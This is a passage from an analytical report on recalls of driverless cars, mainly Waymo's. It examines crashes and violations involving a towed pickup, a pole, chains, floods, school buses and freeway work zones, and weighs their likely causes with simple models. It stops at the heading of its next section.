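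Nobody learned whether the repair worked in other situations. Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars, but the company closed before returning to driverless service. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records the end of the agency's broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. NHTSA had examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which involved a collision. It closed the case without reaching a conclusion, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise's software was no longer on public roads.

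## Waymo: a towed truck, a telephone pole and a flooded road

Unlike Cruise, Waymo kept its cars on the road after its recalls, so later events give some idea of how well the repairs worked. Four of the recalls concern unusual objects or conditions: a pickup being towed at an odd angle, a telephone pole, chains and gates across the road, and a flood. Waymo wrote the recall filings itself, and they contain far less detail than the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash. They briefly describe what the software got wrong, but none gives a cause in the space provided for one.

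### A pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards along a center turn lane. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane on the right. An empty Waymo approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another empty Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and caused no injuries, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

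A vehicle on tow normally swings into line behind the tow truck, because its wheels roll in the direction they point. This pickup's front wheels, which were at the back, pointed to one side. A vehicle in that state settles at the angle at which its wheels, rather than its body, point down the road. If the distance between its axles is L and the wheels are turned by an angle δ, its far end travels to one side of the tow truck's line by:

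offset = L × sin δ

If the axles are 3.5 metres apart and the wheels are turned by 20 degrees, the offset is about 1.2 metres and stays constant while the truck drives straight.

Waymo's software detected the pickup but wrongly predicted its motion. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks but doesn't give the path the software predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing back into line, as a trailer would, and clear the Waymo's lane. Or it may have treated the pickup as a vehicle moving under its own power and wrongly predicted its path from the direction it faced.

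A much simpler prediction would probably have worked, because the pickup was moving along the road at a steady offset and its recent positions showed where it would be a second later. As in Tempe, the software seems to have relied too much on how such an object usually moves and too little on how this one was moving. Better inference from the same data would have prevented both collisions, so it is reasonable to describe the failure as missing understanding, although the situation was also very unusual.

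Waymo began installing a software update nine days later and finished on 12 January 2024, before it filed the recall for 444 vehicles. It has not published what the update changed. A special case for towed vehicles would fix only that problem, while giving more weight to measured motion would also help with other things that move strangely.

### A pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo was driving to collect a passenger in Phoenix when it pulled over in an alley and hit a wooden telephone pole at 8 mph. Poles stood on both sides of the alley at road level, with no kerb in front of them, and yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles (Wessling, 2024, *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*). The crash damaged the car but hurt nobody.

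According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), this kind of collision could happen only when four conditions coincided:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driving surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

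Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. Without such an estimate, a car would brake hard for every plastic bag. A planner can multiply the score by the chance of contact to get the expected damage of a path. If a pole's score is a hundredth of what it should be, such a planner would treat certain contact with the pole as it should treat a 1% chance of contact.

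Safe Autonomy's *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on Koopman's blog, raises the question of how a low score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. The other three conditions may explain it. Where the map had a hard edge, the car kept away from the pole whatever its score, and a parked car or a bin beside the pole would have had the same effect. If each condition held independently in one pole encounter in 20, all four would coincide only once in 160,000 encounters. But the conditions weren't independent, because an alley with poles at road level and a passenger waiting for a pickup brings several of them together. Testing in such alleys would therefore have found the fault much sooner than ordinary driving.

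The damage score makes this a clearer case of missing understanding than most. The perception system detected the pole, but the software misjudged what would happen if the car hit it. An engineer could still call the mistake a labelling error.

Within about two weeks, Waymo updated the software on all 672 cars to respond better to poles and similar permanent objects, and added hard road edges near poles to the map. The map change would keep a car away from a pole even if the software still classified the pole as harmless, so an end to pole collisions would not by itself show that the software had learned that hitting a pole damages a car. The map also doesn't help with new obstacles, such as a skip left in the road overnight.

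### Chains and gates

NHTSA had opened an investigation into Waymo eight days before the pole crash. NHTSA's *PE24016 Open Resume* cites collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, as well as apparent violations of traffic rules. In several of these incidents, the cars hit "clearly visible objects" that a competent driver would avoid, according to the agency, as quoted in The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

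NHTSA counted seven Waymo collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more from 2024. None of the 16 injured anyone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes them to how its system detected the barriers or how it responded after detecting them. If the software didn't detect a chain properly, the fault was in the sensors or perception, but if it detected the chain and drove on, the fault was in how the software interpreted a chain across a road.

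Chains are hard to detect at a distance. If a lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart vertically, the gap between them at 50 metres is about 9 centimetres, so most would pass above or below a chain 3 centimetres thick. At 15 metres the gap is less than 3 centimetres, and at least one beam should hit the chain. A car doing 25 mph needs about 9 metres to stop, so at low speeds the lidar should detect the chain in time, provided the software doesn't filter out a thin line of echoes as noise. Gates are much bigger, so a sensing limit is unlikely to explain hitting one.

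Waymo says it had already identified the problem and was working on it when NHTSA began to investigate. It released a software fix on 7 November 2024, which reached the whole fleet by 26 December. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, when some cars may still have had the old software. Waymo says the release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gives no figures. In May 2025, it recalled the old software in 1,212 vehicles. NHTSA closed its investigation that July, citing this recall, the pole recall and its own analysis of the data.

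### Slowing down for deep water

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be impassable, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car slowed but drove in, and the flood swept it into a creek (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, saying they tended to "slow but not stop" for such water on higher-speed roads.

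Slowing down makes sense in shallow water, where the main danger is that the tyres ride up on a film of water and lose their grip, but it doesn't stop a car from floating in deeper water. If the underside of a car has an area of 8 square metres, every 10 centimetres the water rises above it supports another 0.8 tonnes. A car weighing 2.2 tonnes will float once the water is about 28 centimetres above its underside, or roughly 45 centimetres above the road, as long as little water leaks in. Its tyres lose grip well before that, and a current can then push the car sideways however slowly it is driving.

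The car therefore needed to estimate the water's depth. Its cameras could capture only the surface, and smooth water reflects most of a laser pulse away from the lidar. Standing water is level, however, so if the stored map records the road's height, software can calculate the depth at any point by subtracting the road's height there from the height of the water's edge. Human drivers make a rougher estimate from how far the water comes up the kerb or other cars' wheels. The car may have had the information it needed, but Waymo has not said whether its software estimates depth.

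Even without a depth, a car can weigh the risks. It should stop if

p × (cost of entering deep water) > (cost of stopping)

where p is the chance that the water is too deep. If being swept away is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop whenever p is above 0.1%. Software that had labelled the water potentially impassable had presumably passed that threshold.

However, the software may have rated stopping as dangerous, because a stationary car on a 40 mph road could get hit from behind. This would explain why Waymo limited the defect to higher-speed roads. The failure would then be a rule gap, because the software treated a possible rear-end crash as worse than a possible flood. If the software detected the water but had no estimate of what deep water does to a car, missing understanding would be the better description. The filing is consistent with both explanations.

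### Keeping the cars away from floods

On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, in effect shrinking their ODD. It used weather-based controls and map changes to keep them off higher-speed roads when the risk of flooding was high. This was an interim remedy, and in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final one. Waymo said it was working on further software safeguards, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*. It is unclear whether it has since finished them.

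Engineers can apply a restriction without knowing why the car failed. It works as well for a bad depth estimate as for a badly ranked rule, and Waymo could put it in place within hours. But engineers have to predict where the dangerous conditions will occur, and a car that encounters them anyway is no better at handling them.

A storm in Atlanta exposed both weaknesses a month later. On 20 May more than 2 inches (5 centimetres) of rain fell on the city during the afternoon rush hour, according to AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). One empty Waymo drove into a flooded road and had to be recovered, and the company said the water had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others. Waymo said the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service sent its alert, one of the inputs to the company's weather monitoring.

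Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was in one of the cars. In AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), she describes getting stuck three times on what should have been a 20-minute trip. The car first tried to pull over for safety but chose a flooded church car park. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Later it took the lane with more water and got stuck under a bridge, while other cars got through in the next lane. Knudsen says a customer service agent reversed the car out twice. According to Waymo's description of remote assistance, the agent would have proposed the path and the software would have followed it.

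Her account is one passenger's impression, but it doesn't match the defect described in the recall. The San Antonio car detected the water and slowed down. If Knudsen's car really entered the water at normal speed, its software either failed to detect the flood or classified it as harmless. The car park also illustrates a problem with restricting the ODD, because a car that has left its ODD in a flood can't choose a safe place to stop unless it can recognise water.

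Waymo suspended service in several cities and resumed it in Atlanta after a week. Service in San Antonio had been on hold since late April, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo did not answer when AJC asked how one of its cars would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast can predict.

Waymo's next big test was a storm in San Francisco on 18 November 2026. The company tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, then paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). By then one of its cars had stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes and was blocking one of the few passable lanes, Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*. A passenger elsewhere in the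 city said his Waymo had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach support. Koopman had urged companies to plan for this kind of surge, in which many robotaxis need help at once.

Stopping in front of water is a much safer mistake than driving into it. But the stop doesn't show that Waymo has fixed the defect, because Oak Street is a city street and the recall concerned faster roads. People also misjudged the water that morning, and firefighters rescued two people from cars stuck in floodwater in another part of the city.

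### How long the tail is

In each of these cases, Waymo's cars got into trouble and the company then made a change. Waymo's mileage gives a rough idea of how far this process can take a fleet. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare situation, each of which turns up once per 100 million miles on average, and engineers fix each kind perfectly as soon as a car has met it. After m million miles, the fleet will have met this share of them:

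1 − e^(−m/100)

| Miles driven | Kinds met | Kinds left | Average miles between events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 million | 95 | 905 | 110,000 |
| 100 million | 632 | 368 | 270,000 |
| 200 million | 865 | 135 | 740,000 |
| 400 million | 982 | 18 | 5.5 million |

Waymo had driven just over 10 million driverless miles when it filed the recall for the towed pickup, and has now driven more than 200 million. On these assumptions, it would have met about 9.5% of the kinds by that first recall and about 86% by now. The remaining 135 would still cause an event every 740,000 miles, or two or three a week for a fleet driving 2 million miles a week.

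The most important assumption is that all the kinds are equally rare. Suppose instead that half of the events come from 50 kinds that each occur once per 10 million miles, and the other half from 50,000 kinds that each occur once per 10 billion miles. The fleet still starts with one event every 100,000 miles. After 50 million miles, it has encountered nearly all of the more common kinds, and the rate has fallen to about one event every 200,000 miles. After 200 million miles, it has encountered only 2% of the rarer kinds, so the rate has hardly changed. An outsider who saw only the first 50 million miles would probably expect the progress to continue.

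The model also overstates how well repairs work. If each one had only an 80% chance of working, about 200 kinds would be left after 200 million miles, and an event would occur every 500,000 miles. Waymo's cars hit 16 chains and gates over two years before the company finished installing its repair. However, a repair that covers several kinds at once would make progress faster than the table shows.

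Events also come in clusters. One tow truck caused two collisions because every car in the fleet had the same software, and the first collision did not stop the next car from making the same mistake. A storm can put dozens of cars in difficulty within an hour. The average number of miles between events may therefore hide long quiet periods and very bad days. The model also assumes a fixed list of situations, but new cities and changing streets add new kinds.

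Finally, the table counts a scraped bumper and a car in a creek equally. If one event in 100 caused a serious injury, the fleet at 200 million miles would cause one every 74 million miles. Koopman argues that risk matters more than frequency and compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A record of a million lottery tickets would probably contain no prize of $1 million or more, though such prizes exist. Training data can similarly leave out the worst events.

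### Whether floods and towed trucks are edge cases

Koopman calls a situation an edge case if the training data contained too few examples of it, however common it is on the road. His team found that a perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction sites. Edge cases can also be new combinations of ordinary things. All four of Waymo's failures are edge cases by this standard.

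If a failure counts as a rare-situation failure only when the situation is unusual, the towed pickup is the best example of the three cases. Pickups, tow trucks and turning lanes are common, but this combination of them was unusual. Waymo called it "exceptionally rare", which is plausible but hard to prove from a single truck. One encounter in about 10 million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere between once every 2 million miles and once every 400 million.

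Rarity explains the pole and chain collisions less well. Telephone poles are common, and only the combination of conditions that exposed the low damage score was unusual. Waymo's cars had hit chains and gates seven times by April 2024, when they had driven somewhat more than 10 million miles. That is about one collision every 2 million miles, which is often enough for testing to have found the problem.

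Koopman uses flooding as an example of an outlier, a situation so far from anything in the training data that a system would have no basis for a response. That may describe Knudsen's car in Atlanta. In San Antonio, however, Waymo's software could already recognise a flooded lane as potentially impassable and had a response to it, but that response was wrong on faster roads.

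## Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers encounter school buses on most weekdays, unlike floods or oddly towed trucks. In Texas, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or the stop sign on its side swung out, unless the bus is on the far side of a divided highway (Community Impact, 2025). They must wait until the signals are off, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past buses showing these signals in Austin and Atlanta, often after stopping or slowing down for them.

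### Making way for a bus that was not leaving

Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The software was supposed to stop for school buses with active signals. It was also supposed to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", a category that includes public buses and school buses. The two aims came into conflict in this way:

1. The car stopped or slowed down for a school bus, as it should.
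2. While it was yielding, the software concluded that the car might be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
3. The software gave clearing the way priority over staying still, so the car drove on while the bus's signals were still active.

Making way is sensible in other situations, such as when a city bus is trying to pull out from a stop. Waymo says the software already had this feature and that it had not caused the problem before. The release of 20 August 2025 introduced a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and with that method the software began to classify the car as blocking someone.

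| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases the new software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on |
| 25 September | First of 12 citations that Waymo traces to the fault |
| October | Engineers identify the fault and write a correction |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to release the correction ahead of the normal schedule |
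| 5 to 17 November | The update reaches all affected cars |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |

None of these cases led to a collision. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo on 24 November in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall. The Safety Board made its decision eight days later.

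According to the filing, the repaired software no longer ranks moving out of the way above staying still for a school bus with active signals. The update also included other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, but the filing doesn't describe them or state whether Waymo also corrected the new prediction method.

### A new fault from an old rule

An unchanged rule can start to cause errors when its inputs change. Suppose the software moves the car whenever it estimates more than a 50% chance that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. For a school bus picking up children, the old prediction method might have estimated 20% and the new one 60%, so the car would now drive off. Waymo has not published the real figures.

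Ordinary tests can miss a fault like this. Suppose one in 10,000 encounters in a test set involves a stopped school bus, and the new method gets 30% of those wrong. These mistakes add only 0.003 percentage points to the overall error rate, so the new method could be more accurate on average and still be much worse around school buses. Road tests in the summer holidays wouldn't have helped much, because few school buses run then.

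A bad update also makes the whole fleet worse at the same rule at once, which doesn't happen with human drivers. Koopman concludes that Waymo's record of more than 100 million miles was weak evidence of how safe its latest software was, because the cars had driven most of those miles with earlier versions. That criticism is fair for school buses, but the record is more useful for estimating the cars' overall crash rate, provided that the rate stays steady between versions.

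### Passes the recall doesn't explain

Koopman thinks the recall notice doesn't match the videos, because in many of them the cars never visibly stopped or slowed down. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin school district, similarly said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treat a school bus like a stop sign and that some don't stop at all. A car that stops and then goes fits Waymo's account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the software treated the sign on the bus like a sign on a post.

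All 19 violations recorded in Austin happened by 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Atlanta's schools had reported six more by then, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). Waymo traced only 12 citations to the fault, so about half of the 25 recorded passes had another cause or one Waymo had not identified.

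Some of those passes may have happened before the new software existed, because Atlanta's count begins in May. Koopman asks in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* whether the problem was old or new. The recall filing suggests that it was partly old and partly new. Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of passing school buses, which implies that the cars had sometimes passed them before.

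The best-known Atlanta case happened on 22 September. The first case in the filing has the same date, but the filing doesn't give its location. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a driverless Waymo approached the right side of a school bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove across the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and turned left down the road past the extended stop arm.

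Waymo told reporters that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, and that the car had kept a safe distance from the children, according to The Washington Times (2025). That would make the failure a sensing limit. But the children were getting off on the car's side of the bus. The crossing arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper to keep children where the driver can see them, was also on that side. A person who saw children leaving a school bus would know it was letting them off, even without seeing the lights. If the software detected the children and the bus, missing understanding would describe the failure better.

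### After the update

On 20 November the Austin school district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) says that five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo said in a 5 November letter that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a student had just crossed in front of the Waymo and was still in the road when the car drove past the bus.

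The cars in those five cases may still have had the old software, because Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November. This makes the cases weaker evidence that the update failed.

That explanation doesn't cover the later passes. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports that on 1 December a Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists three more violations that month and one on 12 January 2026, which brought the district's total to 24. On 14 January, a Waymo passed a bus on a route for children with special needs. Talk1370 reports another case on 25 March.

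In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes for four hours of tests. Waymo described this as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". It would have had little reason to do so if the only problem had been how its software ranked two rules, so the company seems to have thought that the software also had trouble recognising the signals.

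Waymo refused to suspend service at school bus times. When one of its cars was later swept into a creek, in 2026, it restricted where its cars could drive that same day. Koopman wanted a similar change to the ODD for school buses, and suggested that Waymo could make it by using the district's bus-tracking app to avoid the buses, putting safety drivers in its cars, or having the software treat every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off.

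### A wrong answer from remote assistance

The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. Its preliminary account of the 12 January incident, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a different failure from the one in the recall.

A school bus was picking up children on an undivided road, with red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on the Waymo's side of the road before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo then drove past the stop arms.

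The software got the most important thing right by stopping when human drivers around it didn't. It then drove past the bus because a human agent gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB hasn't said why the agent made that mistake. The agent may have had a poor view, or may have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus's signals were off.

Still, the question suggests that the software could not reliably detect whether the signals were on, even in daylight and clear weather. Waymo's repair doesn't help with that, because a rule to stay stopped for a bus with active signals works only if the software detects them.

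This incident also involved a ranking, because the agent's answer overrode whatever had made the car stop. Waymo could instead let the car move only when the agent and the software both conclude that the signals are off. If each wrongly concluded this for 2% of buses with their signals on, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong for 0.04% of those buses. But some cars would wait unnecessarily, for example behind an empty bus whose stop arm had jammed. Waymo has remote staff partly to get cars out of situations like that.

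NHTSA had already asked, in a December 2025 letter titled *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, what part remote staff played and what criteria they used to decide that a car could pass a stopped school bus. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and Koopman expects its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### The federal query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and NHTSA will also look for the causes of the incidents that followed the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update.

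The update may still have made incidents less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks of term, while the repaired software had been in use for roughly a full school year, or about 36 weeks of term, by the time NHTSA opened the query. If the update had cut the weekly rate of incidents by 70%, there would still have been about 11 incidents after it for every nine before. This assumes that NHTSA's count runs to autumn 2026 and includes few incidents from before September 2025.

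The public record differs from NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents it counted came after the update. Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 passes before the update was complete, but only seven later ones in Austin have known dates. If NHTSA counted the earlier 25, it must also have counted at least 26 later cases, most of which are not public. It may have learned of them from Waymo, which it had asked to report every such incident the company knew about. The totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), and the agency's summary lists only eight citations from Austin, so it is unclear how far the counts overlap.

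Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. Austin's figures partly support this. The district had issued 25 tickets by early March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), which suggests it had recorded few or no violations since mid-January. But a car gets a ticket only if a camera or a witness catches the violation. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, while many places have none.

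### Whether people do any better

When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Before deciding on the recall, its Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the filing gives no figures. Waymo's chief safety officer also said its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That figure covers all kinds of driving, so it could be true even if the cars were bad at stopping for school buses.

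Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally too. Austin's bus cameras now catch a little over 7,000 passes, compared with 10,000 to 12,000 annually before the district installed them. Koopman points out that there are far more human drivers than Waymos. He divides Waymo's 24 violations by its about 200 cars in Austin and gets 12%, compared with roughly 1% for human drivers, and suggests that Waymo's record may be ten times worse.

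His comparison is unfair to Waymo in that its cars each drive about four times as far as a typical private car. By NHTSA's figures for October 2025, about 2,000 Waymos drove 2 million miles a week, or 1,000 miles each. Adjusting for mileage would shrink a tenfold difference to between two and three times. But robotaxis drive many of their miles at night or in the middle of the day, when few school buses are out, so the true gap could be larger.

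The best measure would be how often a driver who encounters a stopped school bus fails to wait. If each of the 200 Waymos encountered one such bus every school day, 24 passes in about 90 school days would be one pass per 750 encounters. Nobody has published the actual number of encounters for Waymo or for human drivers. NHTSA has asked Waymo for its figure.

The district's police also compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. About 98% of drivers who got a ticket in the first semester didn't get a second one, while "the Waymos were not learning", Travis Pickford, the force's assistant chief, told The Texas Tribune. But the 98% figure isn't good evidence that people learn from tickets. If about 1% of all drivers get a ticket in a semester by chance, then about 99% of those who get one won't get another, even if they learn nothing from the first. The fall in total violations since the cameras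 arrived is better evidence that fines work.

### Ranking, prediction or the reason for stopping

A wrongly ranked rule is the best-supported explanation for the 12 citations that Waymo traced to the August software. The software detected the bus and began to yield, so a sensing limit is unlikely. School buses are also too common to count as an edge case in the narrower sense. If the software had ranked staying still for the bus higher, the cars would have waited regardless of what it predicted.

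The prediction error was also a cause, because without it the bad ranking would probably have stayed hidden, as it had before. ISO's distinction between a weakness and the condition that triggers it fits this case only loosely, because the trigger was another part of Waymo's own software. Fixing the ranking was still the better choice, since it also protects against future prediction errors of the same kind.

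Missing understanding could explain why the software made the prediction error. As Koopman notes, a school bus doesn't leave until its door is closed and its signals are off, so a car can't hold it up before then. The signals that required the car to stop also showed that the bus was not about to leave. Yet one part of the software treated the bus as loading while another treated it as waiting to go. A driver with a coherent picture of the scene could not have believed both. This argument is weaker if the priority vehicle was something else, such as an ambulance behind the Waymo, because then the two rules conflict and a person might hesitate too.

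A deeper failure would be software that does not account for why cars must stop for school buses, which is largely to protect children whom the bus hides from view. In the recall filing, Waymo plays down the danger by noting that the cars' sensors could still detect people while passing a bus. But at 15 mph, with half a second's delay before braking at 7 m/s², a car needs more than 6 metres to stop. If a child runs out from in front of the bus closer than that, the car can't stop in time, however good its sensors are. Software that took hidden children into account would have had a strong reason to wait, even if it wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus. Waymo has not disclosed whether its software estimates this risk.

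Investigators have described only one of the later incidents in detail. In that one, the car asked a person and got a wrong answer, which is a different fault with the same result, so the later incidents don't show that Waymo got the ranking wrong again. A series of different faults is somewhat more likely if the software follows a rule about lights and stop arms without representing the danger to children, because any fault in applying the rule can then send the car past the bus. But a growing number of different faults would also turn up simply because cameras and federal investigators were looking for them.

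NHTSA could learn more by sorting the later cases by what the car did. Cars that stopped and then left without consulting an agent would suggest that the ranking still doesn't work, cars that never slowed down would suggest a perception problem, and cars that left on an agent's advice would suggest a problem with remote assistance. Waymo's engineers could also test for understanding by having children climb down from a school bus with broken lights and no stop arm. If the car waited for the children, it would be responding to more than the bus's signals.

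## Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Driving into closed freeway lanes, like passing school buses, was a fault that came back after Waymo had repaired it. In April and May 2026 its driverless cars entered freeway lanes that road crews had closed for construction. Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated their software and began sending them back in late June. By October they were entering closed lanes again.

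### Thirteen entries on three days

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, contains Waymo's account of the spring incidents. On 11 April, a car in Phoenix drove past signs for a ramp closure and into a freeway construction zone. The same thing happened five times on 19 April. The crews had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have known about them before the cars set out. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of closures.

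On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closure and into lanes under construction. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that one couple's car sped through a construction zone with police chasing it. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and its Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. None of the 13 entries caused a collision or injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

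Thirteen is a minimum, because Waymo says it also considered "other events", which it doesn't describe. But the 13 known entries happened on only three days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so these entries may come from as few as three badly handled closures.

### Two causes joined by "and/or"

Waymo left the cause field blank, as it had in its earlier filings, but its description of the defect gave two causes. The cars failed to recognise the construction zone, "and/or" they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. For Phoenix, Waymo mentioned only the failure to recognise the closure signs, but for the Bay Area it gave both causes without saying which applied to which car.

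A self-driving car has to infer from a line of cones that the lane beyond them is closed, even though its stored map may still show an ordinary lane. Under US guidelines, crews on a 55 mph road can leave up to 110 feet (34 metres) between cones along a closed lane, so a car that treats cones only as objects to avoid has plenty of room to drive between them.

Waymo doesn't name the other hazards. They could include traffic merging where a lane ends, or a rear-end crash after braking on a fast road. A closed lane is often empty, so software that steers away from other vehicles may treat it as the safest place to go.

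The two causes can also work together. Suppose the planner compares the expected cost of entering the lane with the expected cost of staying out. It will enter if

q × C < r

where q is the software's estimate of the chance that the lane is closed, C is the cost it assigns to entering a closed lane, and r is the expected cost of staying out. In these invented examples, r is 1.

| Situation | q | C | q × C | Does the car enter? |
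|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition and ranking both work | 90% | 100 | 90 | No |
| Recognition fails | 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Ranking is wrong | 90% | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Both are partly wrong | 10% | 8 | 0.8 | Yes |

In the last row, correcting either error would have kept the car out. The right cost gives 10% × 100 = 10, and the right estimate gives 90% × 8 = 7.2, both well above 1.

The cases in the last three rows would look the same to a passenger or a police officer. Waymo's engineers could tell them apart if the software logs something like q. If the software logged the lane as probably closed and the car entered anyway, the error was in the ranking, much as it was when the software ranked clearing the way above waiting for a school bus.

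With a sensible ranking, even a slight suspicion of a closure should keep a car out. In the example, a 2% chance would be enough. Recognition alone could therefore be at fault only if the software missed the closure almost completely. That would be a little surprising, because the cars passed closure signs, cones and flashing lights, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. The ranking is a plausible contributor in the Bay Area, although the numbers in Waymo's software could be very different from those in the example.

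A sensing limit is a less plausible cause. Work-zone signs and cones are usually reflective so that drivers can see them at night, and Waymo didn't mention a sensor problem in its filing.

### What each part of the repair could do

Waymo filed the recall with NHTSA on 17 June, describing the remedy only in outline. An amended filing dated 2 July gives more detail. Waymo began installing the software update on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

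| Part of the remedy | Cause it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of construction zones | Failure to recognise the zone | May not work for unfamiliar layouts |
| Higher priority for construction zones over other hazards | Wrong ranking | Works only if the car recognises the zone |
| Lower speed when the car may be in a zone | Neither, but makes an entry less dangerous | The car must at least suspect where it is |
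| Better identification of planned closures | Failure to recognise the zone | Misses unplanned or altered closures |
| More remote assistance after an entry | Neither, but may help the car get out | Takes time |

Slowing down could make road workers much safer. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 75 metres to stop from 65 mph but only about 25 metres from 35 mph. If a worker were standing 50 metres ahead, the slower car would stop in time, while the faster one would reach the worker at about 42 mph.

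Remote assistance would usually come too late at freeway speed, since a car at 65 mph covers 290 metres in ten seconds. It makes more sense once the car has slowed down or stopped.

Several parts of the remedy depend on the car detecting the construction zone. It can't give the zone the right priority without recognising it, and it won't slow down unless it judges that it may be in one. If the software misreads an odd arrangement of cones on the approach, it may well do so again inside the zone, so these safeguards could fail together.

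Data on planned closures doesn't have this weakness, because it comes from outside the car. It would have suited the Phoenix closures, which were all planned. It can't help with a lane that a crew closes after a crash, and it can give the car wrong information if the crew starts early or closes a different lane.

### The failure returns

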